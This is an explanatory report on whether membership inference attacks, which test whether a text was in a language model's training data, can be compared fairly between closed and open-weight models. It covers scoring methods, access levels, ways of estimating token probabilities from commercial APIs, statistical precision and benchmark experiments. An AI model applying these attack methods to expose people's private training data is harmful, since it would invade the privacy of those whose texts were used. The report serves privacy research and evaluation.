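# Can training-data privacy attacks be compared fairly between closed and open-weight language models?

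## What a membership inference attack measures, and what closed and open models let an attacker see

A membership inference attack scores a text and uses the score to predict whether the text was in a model's training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where researchers showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a particular genome was in a database. Others later applied the method to image classifiers and then to large language models.

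Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it. A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a host, and outsiders send it text through an application programming interface (API) and pay for the replies. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) already reports attack results for both kinds on the same set of Wikipedia texts, covering the open-weight models Pythia and Qwen3 and the closed models Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

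Suppose a doctor once posted a paragraph about an unusual patient on a small website, and a researcher wants to know whether two models were trained on it. The first is one of Meta's Llama models, which she can download and run on the paragraph to get the exact probability of every word. She can do the same for ten thousand other paragraphs, paying only for electricity. The second is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which she can reach only through the API. She sends the first half of the paragraph, asks for a continuation, and gets back text with no probabilities attached. Her attack on Llama flags 30% of the paragraphs she believes were in the training data, and her attack on Claude flags 8%. Claude may leak less about its training data, or her attack on it may be weaker because she sees only its text. The paragraphs may also have been in Llama's training data but not Claude's, in which case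 the 8% is mostly false alarms. She can't determine which explanation is right from the two percentages, and she has no list of either model's training texts to check against.

Closed and open models are hard to compare fairly, partly because attacks on them can measure two different things. One is leakage from the weights, which is what someone with the model's parameters could learn about its training data. The other is leakage through the service, which is what a user of the deployed system could learn within a stated number of queries. A closed model might leak a great deal from its weights but very little through its service.

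Comparing privacy attacks on closed and open models has practical uses. A hospital choosing between a downloaded model and a commercial one wants to know which is more likely to expose patients whose records were used in training. An author in a copyright dispute wants evidence that a particular developer used a particular book, and the developers with the most to lose from such disputes seldom disclose their data. Regulators considering different rules for open and closed models would need to know whether the privacy risks differ. Yi and Li add a scientific motive, data contamination, in which a model trained on a benchmark's questions will score too well on it.

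### The task

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger draws a training set from a larger pool of data, trains a model on it, and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the adversary receives either an example from the training set or one from the same pool that the model has never seen. The adversary may query the model, then has to guess whether the example was in the training set.

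In practice, an attack computes a membership score for each text, and the attacker picks a threshold and classifies every text scoring above it as a member. Some papers use low scores to indicate membership, which makes no real difference. Here, a higher score always means the text is more likely to be a member.

In the game, members and non-members differ only in that the model trained on the members, so any success beyond guessing must come from the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that tests on language models easily break this condition. If members and non-members also differ in another way, such as date, an attack can score well on a model that holds no trace of the members. A classifier that never queries the model may even do better than the attack.

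### ROC curves, AUC and confident detections

Each threshold gives a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. As the attacker lowers the threshold, both rates rise from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR, with the FPR on the horizontal axis. Pure guessing gives a diagonal line. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot as the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

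Here are two invented attacks, each run on ten members and ten non-members.

| | Members' scores | Non-members' scores | AUC | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90, 88, 85, 81, 79, 74, 70, 66, 61, 55 | 97, 95, 40, 38, 35, 31, 28, 22, 17, 12 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Attack B | 99, 98, 67, 62, 57, 53, 52, 47, 42, 37 | 75, 70, 65, 60, 55, 50, 45, 40, 35, 30 | 0.60 | 20% |

Ten members and ten non-members make 100 pairs. In attack A, every member outscores eight of the ten non-members, so the member scores higher in 80 pairs and the AUC is 0.80. But the two highest scores belong to non-members, so an attacker who will tolerate only one false alarm among the ten non-members has to set the threshold above 95 and identifies no members. In attack B, the members scoring 99 and 98 outscore all ten non-members, while the other eight members score higher in only half of their 80 pairs, so the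 AUC is (20 + 40)/100, or 0.60. Attack B is much weaker by AUC, but it identifies two members with no false alarms.

Carlini and colleagues found the pattern of attack A in a real model. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs, held back another 25,000 from the same collection, and guessed "member" wherever the model's error on a photograph was low. The guesses were right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest error, where the guesses should have been most reliable, they were right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Among the 1% with the highest error, they were always right. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which doesn't threaten anyone's privacy, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members.

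AUC and TPR at a low FPR can also rank attacks on language models differently. Yi and Li tested one version of their own attack on OPT-6.7B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 128-word passages. Its AUC was 0.837, but its TPR at an FPR of 5% was 5.8%, when guessing would have given 5%. ReCaLL, an older method that uses the model's probabilities, had a lower AUC on the same test, 0.710, but a higher TPR at the same FPR, 17.3%.

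False positives matter even more when members are rare, as they usually are outside experiments. Suppose one candidate text in a hundred is a member and an attack catches 20% of members. At an FPR of 5%, only about 4% of the texts it flags are members, compared with about 67% at an FPR of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or lower, along with the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale so that low FPRs are visible.

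Following that advice requires many non-members. With ten, the smallest measurable FPR above zero is 10%, and measuring 0.1% takes at least a thousand. Testing a thousand non-members costs little on a downloaded model. On a commercial API, each one may take dozens of paid queries, so Yi and Li limited their test on recent models to 120 members and 120 non-members. They set aside ten of the non-members for use inside the attack, so an FPR of 5% means that five or six of the remaining 110 were wrongly classified as members.

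### How a language model scores a text

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that occur in it. For example, if the tokens of a four-token text have probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25, the text has a probability of 0.01.

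Because such products soon become tiny, researchers work with natural logarithms, or log-probabilities. These are zero for a token the model was certain of and negative for anything else; the further below zero, the greater the surprise. The average log-probability with its sign reversed is the loss:

L(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the token at position i. For the four-token text the loss is 4.61/4, or about 1.15. Papers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (about 3.2 here) and ranks texts in the same order.

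The simplest attack uses the model's unadjusted loss on a text. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. But a good model also predicts plenty of text it has never seen, so a cliché or a standard licence notice will look like a member whether or not it is one. Most of the other standard scores try to correct for how predictable a text would be even if the model had not trained on it.

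The zlib score compares the loss with the text's size after compression by zlib, a file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so the score discounts a low loss that repetition alone could explain. The reference-model score makes the same kind of correction with a second language model. The attacker divides the text's probability under the target model by its probability under the reference model, or subtracts one loss from the other. A text that is easy to predict only for the target model may have been in its training data. This method needs a reference model that resembles the target but did not train on the same texts, which Wu and Cao note can be hard to find in practice.

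In Min-K%, the attacker chooses a percentage k and averages the log-probabilities of only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The reasoning is that an unseen text tends to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, while a member tends not to. With k at 25%, the four-token text above scores log 0.1, about −2.3. A refinement, Min-K%++, also compares each token's log-probability with the average and spread over the whole vocabulary at that position.

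ReCaLL measures the log-probability a model assigns to a text twice, first on its own and then with known non-members placed before it. The score is the ratio of the two log-probabilities. Adding the non-members tends to lower the log-probability more for members than for non-members, so a large relative drop suggests membership. The attacker needs texts that are certain to be non-members, and for a model with undisclosed training data these are usually texts written after the model was finished.

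All five scores start from the log-probability of each token in a text the attacker supplies. The attacker's access to the model determines whether they can obtain these log-probabilities.

### Levels of access

With text-only access, the lowest level, the attacker sees only the text the model generates. The attacker can still estimate a word's probability by asking for the next word many times and counting how often that word appears. But a hundred samples are too few to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

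The next level of access is knowing the tokenization, meaning how the model splits a text into tokens. Some attacks on closed models need this to align their estimates with the model's tokens, but Yi and Li point out that many commercial developers keep their tokenizers private.

With log-probability access, the attacker also sees the probability the model gives to some or all tokens. Computing the loss requires the probability of each token in the supplied text, while Min-K%++ requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position.

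Papers use different names for these levels of access. Yi and Li use "black-box" only for text-only access and classify Min-K% as "gray-box". In Wu and Cao's survey, a black-box attacker can see the loss, so Min-K% counts as black-box. Two papers can therefore both report black-box results even though their attackers had quite different access to the model, which can mislead anyone comparing them.

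### What the commercial services return in late 2026

The main commercial services offer only partial access to log-probabilities, and none for several leading models. According to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, a developer can request log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates, with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. But the attacks above need log-probabilities for tokens the attacker supplies.

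A tester can try to get around this by sending the start of the paragraph, asking for one more token, and looking for the true next token among the 20 alternatives. Repeating this for each token in a 200-token paragraph takes about 200 requests. When the true token is not among the 20, the tester learns only that its probability was no higher than the lowest one listed. This affects Min-K% most, because it relies on the tokens with the lowest probabilities, which are likely to be missing from the list.

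Even this partial view is not available from every model. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which makes it answer without working through the problem first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so testers get no log-probabilities from those two. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's reference page says only that support can differ by model. A tester who turns reasoning off to get log-probabilities is testing the model in a different state from the one most people use.

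Anthropic offers a compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty. It also rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. Temperature controls how random the output is, so a tester cannot set these models to always return their most likely continuation.

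Claude Fable 5.2 presents a further obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that the model's thinking is always on and that "prefilling", where the developer writes the opening of the model's reply, returns an error. The researcher with the doctor's paragraph therefore cannot enter its first half as the start of Claude's reply and let the model continue. She has to put it in a message and ask for a continuation, and the model reasons about that request before responding. The standard scores, by contrast, are based simply on the probability of the next token given the previous ones.

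Google has moved in the same direction. Its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get log-probabilities for the tokens a model chose, and its API reference describes an average log-probability that also covers only the generated reply. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but failed on the newer models. The reply was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that the feature had stopped working that day on two preview models. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, but these two agree, and the second suggests that an attack on a closed model can become impossible to repeat while the model is still on sale.

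So some closed models expose more than text, and access can differ between two models from the same company. A tester can also run an open-weight model, discard the probabilities and attack it using only the text. A comparison therefore has to report both how the developer released each model and how much the attacker saw in the experiment.

### Open weights and open data

An attacker with a model's full weights can compute the exact log-probability of any text, as often as they like, on a copy that does not change. They can also examine the internal activations and measure how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters. No API offers this much access. However, the weights do not come with a list of the training data.

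Wang and colleagues say their test requires information that the developers of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen do not publish. Although anyone can download these models, nobody outside the companies can be certain whether a given paragraph was in the training data. Testers have to presume membership, often from a text's age or the popularity of the site it came from, as they do with Claude and GPT. A test on Llama can therefore have full access to the probabilities but uncertain labels, and if the labels are wrong, the AUC and TPR will be wrong even when the scores are exact.

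Developers of open-data models publish the training texts as well as the weights. Examples are Pythia, trained on a public collection called the Pile, and OLMo, trained on one called Dolma. Their developers have also published the order in which the texts were used and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. A tester can take a checkpoint and treat the texts already used as members and the later ones as non-members. The developers shuffled the texts beforehand, so the two groups should not differ in date or subject.

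Wu and Cao call full access of this kind impractical as an attack, because someone who has the training data has no need to infer what is in it. They are right, but the same access makes these models useful for testing, because the tester can run the attack as if the data were secret and then check every answer. Their survey puts access to the weights and access to the full training set in a single "white-box" level. Llama and Qwen don't fit that level, because an attacker can get their weights but not their full training data.

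## Statistical arguments about when two attack results can be compared

### Leakage from the weights and leakage through the service

Assuming the researcher with the doctor's paragraph has correct lists of members and non-members, the kind of leakage she wants to compare determines whether her 30% for Llama and 8% for Claude are comparable.

A reader comparing attack results for Claude and an open-weight model may want to know what an outsider can learn from each model as its developer released it. In that case, the difference in access belongs in the comparison. But she may instead want to know how much the weights of both models leak, perhaps because she worries that someone will steal Claude's. She can't determine that from the same two results.

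A researcher can equalize access to Claude and Llama by discarding Llama's probabilities and sending both models the same number of requests. This fairly compares two services, such as Claude and a hospital chatbot that runs on Llama and shows users only text. But it understates what Llama leaks as a download, because a real attacker would keep the probabilities.

*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of formal definitions of privacy attacks, formalizes the distinction in its version of the membership game. The challenger either gives the attacker the model or answers the attacker's queries through an "oracle". The oracle may return probabilities or only the model's top answer, and it may stop answering after N queries. Leakage through the service therefore depends on these settings, and a figure such as 8% means little unless the tester reports N and what the service returned.

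Salem and colleagues also measure success against a baseline G, the success rate of an attacker with the same background knowledge but no access to the model. The attacker's advantage is (success rate − G)/(1 − G). An attack that classifies 70% of texts correctly has an advantage of 0.4 if random guessing would classify 50% correctly. If the attacker could have classified 65% correctly from the texts' dates alone, the advantage is only 0.14. Two models attacked with equal accuracy may therefore leak different amounts if the tester used different texts for each.

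### Extra access cannot hurt the best attacker

Someone who holds a model's weights can run any text-only attack that a customer of the service can run. If the attack sends the model N requests and scores the replies, the holder can run the model privately, send the same requests, ignore the probabilities and score the replies in the same way. The replies come from the same distribution, so the attack has the same TPR and FPR. Therefore, at every FPR, the best attack that uses the weights has at least as high a TPR as the best text-only attack.

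*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that when someone processes the outputs of a procedure without going back to the original data, the results "can only become more difficult to tell apart". Here the attacker tries to distinguish a model trained on a text from one that was not, and the generated replies are a processed form of the model's weights.

The argument assumes that the private copy behaves like the service, but a commercial service may add hidden instructions, filters or web search. If a search finds the doctor's paragraph, Claude can quote it without having trained on it. The researcher would have to turn search off before treating the quotation as leaked training data.

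A text-only result on a closed model therefore gives a lower bound on what its weights leak, but no upper bound. Although Claude's result is 8%, an attacker with more access to the model might be able to identify half the members. The argument also does not show that Llama's weights leak more than Claude's, because it compares two ways of attacking one model.

To show that one model leaks more than another, a tester needs a lower bound on the first model's leakage and an upper bound on the second's. Attacks supply only lower bounds. Upper bounds come from guarantees about the training, such as differential privacy, where the developer adds enough noise that no single text can change the model much. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) derives one such bound. If half the candidate texts are members and the privacy parameter ε is 0.4, an attacker can never be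 more than 60% sure that a particular text is a member. Without such a guarantee, a low score may just mean that nobody has tried a better attack.

### Why published scores need not rise with access

Carlini and colleagues derive the theoretically best attack from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests. For a fixed FPR, an attack achieves the highest TPR by setting a threshold on a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of obtaining the model from training data that include the text, divided by the probability of obtaining it from data that do not.

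Nobody can compute that ratio for a large neural network, so Carlini and colleagues approximate it with an attack called LiRA. They train many reference models, some with the example and some without, and fit a normal distribution to each group's losses on the example. They check which distribution better explains the target model's loss. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that attacks with more reference models perform better. An attacker with more computing power can therefore get a higher score against the same model.

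Researchers disagree about how much the weights add once an attacker has the probabilities. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that training produces a set of parameters θ with probability proportional to

exp(−(1/T) · Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

where ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on training example zᵢ and T controls how random the training is. Under this assumption, the best attack needs nothing from the target model except its loss on the tested example, which it compares with the loss typical of models that have not seen the example. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that black-box attacks are as good as white-box ones, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the result as a reason to study only black-box attacks. But their black-box attacker sees the exact loss on a chosen example. For a language model that is log-probability access, so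 the result does not cover someone who sees only Claude's replies.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption itself. They say it fits an idealised form of training whose steps shrink towards zero, whereas developers use stochastic gradient descent, which takes a finite number of larger steps. In their derivation, the best attack uses the gradient and curvature of the loss as well as its value, and an attacker needs the parameters to compute the gradient and curvature. Their derivation makes simplifications too, such as treating the loss as quadratic near its minimum.

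They built an attack based on this result and compared it with LiRA, which used 127 reference models. On small networks that classify shopping records, the new attack had an AUC of 0.703 against LiRA's 0.644, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified 7.5% of members against LiRA's 1.0%. On a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, it did worse than LiRA, with an AUC of 0.542 against 0.568, even though the attacker in both tests had the parameters and knew every other training record. The shopping result is reasonable evidence that access to the weights can improve an attack, but the networks had only 32 hidden neurons, so it gives little idea of the size of the effect in a large language model.

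A published attack with more access to a language model can also do worse than one with less. On OPT-6.7B, for example, Yi and Li's text-only attack had a higher AUC than ReCaLL, which uses log-probabilities. Having log-probabilities is no disadvantage, because an attacker could use them to calculate the word frequencies that the text-only attack has to estimate by sampling. ReCaLL's lower score must therefore come from how it uses the probabilities. Any gap between a published score on a closed model and one on an open model could likewise come from how the attacks use their access.

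### Whether an attack can prove that a model used a text

*Position* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that membership inference cannot prove that a production model was trained on a particular text, as an author might need to prove to a judge. The argument also matters for comparing models, because it concerns the false positive rate, and a true positive rate is meaningless unless the false positive rate is also known.

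The statistical arguments start from the premise that proving a model trained on a text requires a known and low FPR. If an attack flags the doctor's paragraph, the judge has to know how likely the attack was to flag it even if the model had never trained on it. This is true of both closed and open-data models. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) adds that a low overall FPR can mislead. It found that attacks with a low FPR across a whole dataset often flagged non-members that closely resembled the members they had caught, at rates up to several thousand times higher than the overall FPR. A developer accused of using the doctor's paragraph could bring similar case reports to court and show that the attack flags those too.

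Zhang and colleagues next define the FPR that a tester should measure. They suppose that the developer has collected a dataset containing the text and flips a coin to decide whether to delete the text before training. The FPR is the probability that the attack flags the text, taken over all the models that training could produce after the deletion. The rate at which the attack flags other non-members may be quite different. In their example, a model that never saw the text has a loss of 0 on it half the time, because training is random, and a loss of 1 otherwise. Its loss on every other non-member is always 1. An attack that flags losses below 0.5 has an FPR of 50% for that text, but a test on the other non-members would give 0%. The definition applies to both open-data and closed models.

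The next premise is that testers cannot, in practice, obtain models from this world. It holds for every outsider testing a closed model, because outsiders know neither the training data nor the exact procedure and could not afford to repeat the training anyway. It also holds for Llama and Qwen, because their training data are unpublished.

For open-data models the premise is weaker than it was in 2024. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. As the reference model, they used a run that OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had already released, with the same data in the same order but without the insertions. With this reference, an attack on documents inserted once reached an AUC of 0.767 but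 identified only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. Attacks with no reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the insertions had measurably changed the model. The experiment gives an FPR averaged over many documents. Estimating the FPR for a single named document, as Zhang and colleagues require, would mean repeating the training many times.

The remaining premise is that no other texts can stand in for the missing models. Texts written after training ended tend to cover different events, so they may be less predictable to the model for that reason alone. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the tester has to trust the developer's stated date. Some of the supposed members may also be non-members. For example, OpenLLaMA has a cutoff of February 2023, but its developers may have collected their scientific papers much earlier.

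Publication affects the rest of the training data, so even an author's unpublished drafts are flawed stand-ins. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia use the published name.

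With an open-data model, a tester can avoid most of these problems by drawing members and non-members at random from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues accept such tests as research on attacks, but note that a low false positive rate on Pythia does not establish a low one on a production model. A researcher therefore can't calibrate a threshold on Pythia and use it on Claude.

They do accept three other kinds of evidence:

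- **Canaries.** The author draws a random string from a set of possible strings, hides it in the text before publication, and later checks how highly the model ranks it within the set. If the author counts the top k of M equally likely strings as a detection, the FPR is at most k/M.
- **Watermarks.** The author uses a secret key to favour certain words throughout the text, then tests the model's output for the same preference. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which this succeeded when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark.
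- **Verbatim extraction.** The author gets the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage from a short prompt. A model that had never trained on the passage would have so many plausible continuations to choose from that it would be very unlikely to produce this one.

None of these methods requires retraining, but some suit a closed model better than others. The ranking test for canaries, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, uses the model's loss on each candidate string, which the main commercial services do not return. Canaries and watermarks also have to be in the text before training. The doctor planted neither, so extraction is the only method left for testing her paragraph on Claude.

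Comparing two models is less demanding than proving that a model was trained on a particular text. The comparison uses average rates over many texts, so a model's odd behavior on a single paragraph has little effect. A difference in dates between members and non-members is a bigger problem because it affects the whole average, and may affect one model's average more than the other's.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats such tests as observational studies, like a medical study in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. Its method corrects for differences between members and non-members without retraining the model, but it requires two assumptions. Among texts with the same recorded features, membership must be as good as random, and every kind of text must have some chance of being a member and some chance of not being one.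 A split by date can violate the second assumption, because a text about an event in 2025 had no chance of entering a dataset that closed in 2024. For a closed model, outsiders can't check the first assumption, since they don't know how the developer chose the data.

### How precise a test on 240 texts can be

Sampling error limits how well two attack results can be compared, even when every label is right. In Yi and Li's test with 120 members and 120 non-members, an FPR of 5% means that the attack wrongly flagged about six non-members as members. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 120 runs from roughly 2% to 11%. Two thresholds that both give an FPR of 5% in the test could therefore have very different FPRs on new texts, and the reported TPRs would then not be comparable.

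The AUC is steadier because it uses every pair of texts. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives its standard error (SE):

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where A is the AUC, m and n are the numbers of members and non-members, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.66 with 120 texts of each kind, Q₁ is 0.493, Q₂ is 0.525 and the standard error is 0.035. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, use the same set but put seven texts of each kind into their prompts, which leaves 113 of each to score and raises the standard error to 0.036. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.59 to 0.73.

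If a tester measures two models on separate sets of this size, their AUCs have to differ by about 0.10 before chance is an unlikely explanation. If the tester uses the same texts for both models, a smaller difference is usually enough, because a text that is easy for one model is often easy for the other. The tester can estimate how much the difference varies by chance by repeatedly resampling the texts with replacement and recomputing the difference each time.

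A larger test would measure the FPR more precisely but cost more. Estimating an FPR of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 non-members. Niu and colleagues made more than 239,000 requests in their small test of Claude 4.5 Haiku and spent $240.70, or about a dollar a text. At that rate, 1,800 non-members would cost nearly $2,000.

### Noise from sampling

With text-only access, the attacker also has to estimate each word's probability from a limited number of samples. Suppose the true next word has a probability of 0.02. The chance that it never appears is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, in 10 samples and 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, in 100 samples. If the word appears once in 10 samples, the estimate is 0.1, five times too high.

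Suppose training on the text had doubled the word's probability from 0.01 to 0.02, which would be strong evidence for an attacker who could see the probabilities. An attacker with only 10 samples would miss the word 90% of the time before the change and 82% after it, and could hardly tell the difference. With 100 samples, those rates fall to 37% and 13%.

A word that never appears has an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so attackers need a nonzero substitute. Niu and colleagues add a tiny constant and give partial credit when the model produces a word of similar meaning. This makes the estimates more stable, but the attack then measures the probability of similar words as well as the correct one.

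The number of samples has a large effect on the results. When Niu and colleagues ran their attack on Pythia-6.9B with the same 32-word texts, the average AUC was 0.683 with 10 samples per word and 0.845 with 100. Across five repeats of each test, the standard deviation was only 0.011 with 10 samples and 0.003 with 100. Using too few samples consistently pulled the score towards 0.5, and repeating the test at the same setting would not have revealed this. These standard deviations also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of texts, since every repeat used the same ones.

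Yi and Li took 100 samples per word on older benchmarks, where they tested only open-weight models, but 10 on the newer set that includes commercial models, to save money. Niu and colleagues did the same. Both papers also used 10 samples for the open-weight models on the newer set, so results within it are comparable in this respect. But a reader who compares an open-weight result from 100 samples with a commercial one from 10 may mistake the effect of the sample count for a difference in privacy.

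## Controlled experiments on models whose training data are known

In the cleanest test of a membership inference attack, the tester flips a coin for each text in a pool, trains the model on the texts that came up heads, and holds back the rest, so that the two groups differ only by chance.

Outsiders can't run this test on Claude or Llama because they don't control the training data, but they can approximate it with open-data models. They can use texts that the developer held out, split the training data at a checkpoint, or train their own models on public data.

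### Standard attacks on Pythia

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, taking members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its held-out test set. They sampled texts from the Pile as a whole and from seven of its sources, including Wikipedia, arXiv and GitHub, and cut each text to at most 200 words.

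The experiment used five attacks, all with access to the model's log-probabilities. Four of them each used a different score (loss, zlib, Min-K% or reference-model). The fifth, the neighborhood attack, replaces a few words in the text and checks whether the original has a much lower loss than the altered copies.

On GitHub, the zlib attack reached an AUC of 0.690 against the largest model. No attack reached 0.6 on any other source. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss attack scored 0.516 on Wikipedia and 0.506 on medical papers from PubMed Central. The reference-model attack did best overall, and its AUC on the whole Pile rose slowly with model size, from 0.511 for the smallest model to 0.558 for the largest.

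Duan and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak results, including the large amount of training data. When they attacked Pythia's intermediate checkpoints, success generally rose sharply in the first few thousand training steps and then declined. They suggest that a model overfits early, when it has seen little text relative to its number of parameters, and generalizes better later. Another explanation is that developers usually make only about one pass, or epoch, over the data. On a separate family of models whose developers had varied the number of passes, attack success rose roughly in line with that number.

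The number of training passes over each source matters for comparisons with closed models, because their developers rarely disclose it. If Anthropic had repeated a medical website four times and Meta had used it once, an attack on texts from that site would probably work better on Claude. Claude would really be leaking more about those texts, but the cause would be the training schedule rather than how either company released its model.

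The remaining explanation is overlap between the non-members and the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the non-member Wikipedia texts also appeared in the training data, compared with 41.0% for PubMed Central and 76.9% for GitHub. If the model has already seen much of a non-member, that text is harder to distinguish from a member. To test this, Duan and colleagues chose new non-members in which at most 20% of the seven-word sequences appeared in the training data. The loss attack's AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia, and the zlib attack's rose from 0.690 to 0.908 on GitHub.

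As Duan and colleagues acknowledge, this experiment is hard to interpret because the filter keeps the non-members that least resemble the training data. A model would find such texts harder to predict whichever half of the Pile it had trained on. Overlap also can't be the whole explanation, since GitHub had the most overlap of any source they report and was still the easiest to attack.

### Near-duplicates and unclear membership

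Suppose a forum copied the doctor's paragraph and changed the patient's age, and a model was trained on the copy but not the original. The original is a non-member by the usual definition, but the model may have learned almost everything in it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) says that near-duplicates like this make exact membership "a blurred target".

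Duan and colleagues tested how attacks treat such texts by altering members slightly. When they replaced between one and 25 tokens with random ones, the loss attack flagged none of the altered texts, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. A random token is out of place in any text, which probably explains much of that result. But they also tried replacing 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary non-members, the attack flagged only 0.8% of the altered arXiv papers and 0.5% of the altered Wikipedia articles. The doctor could therefore get a reassuring result from a model that had trained on a close copy of her paragraph.

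A single label for a whole text also hides which words the model learned. In *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, Tao and Shokri (2026) further trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on texts with the private details marked, then scored each token separately. The score for a whole text correlated only weakly with the scores for its private tokens. In the texts with the highest overall scores, the model had mostly memorized words that were not private. A high score for the doctor's paragraph might come from a stock disclaimer at the end, even if the model had memorized little of the diagnosis.

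Deleting near-duplicates from only one side of the test creates a new difference between members and non-members. MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues released, removes non-members that overlap too much with the training data. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rare document that occurs twice in the original pool. If both copies land in the training set, deduplication deletes one, but if both land in the held-out set, both survive, because the filter compares held-out texts only with training texts.

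Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a text contains and never queries the model, reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of MIMIR's splits. The sound procedure is to deduplicate the whole pool and then divide it at random. Only the developer can do that, because it must be done before training.

### Splitting the training data at a checkpoint

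CheckMIABench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem by splitting an open-data model's training texts at a checkpoint. Texts used before the checkpoint are members, and those used after it are non-members. Pythia's developers cut the deduplicated Pile into pieces of equal length and shuffled them before training, so which pieces fall on each side of the checkpoint is close to random.

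Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000 of 143,000. They drew members from the pieces used in training up to that point, and non-members from the next 1,500 steps. They could not use later steps because the first pass over the data ended at about step 98,500, after which training repeated the same pieces.

They first checked the split with four kinds of blind baseline. Each used a different numerical summary of the text, from word counts to the output of BERT, an older language model. They trained classifiers on 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members and tested them on 1,000 more of each. The AUCs ranged from 0.490 to 0.505, so none of the classifiers could usefully distinguish members from non-members.

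Wang and colleagues then ran six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters: loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++, ReCaLL and MoPe. MoPe adds small random changes to the model's parameters and measures how much the loss on the text rises, so it needs the weights. Every AUC fell between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. At an FPR of 1%, the highest TPR was 2.5%, which MoPe reached on the smallest model, but its TPR on the largest model was only 0.6%.

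The results for OLMo 7B were similar. Wang and colleagues split its training data at step 400,000, about 88% of the way through the first pass. The blind baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.496. ReCaLL had the highest AUC of the five attacks they ran, at 0.521. Its standard error was 0.013, so the result is compatible with guessing.

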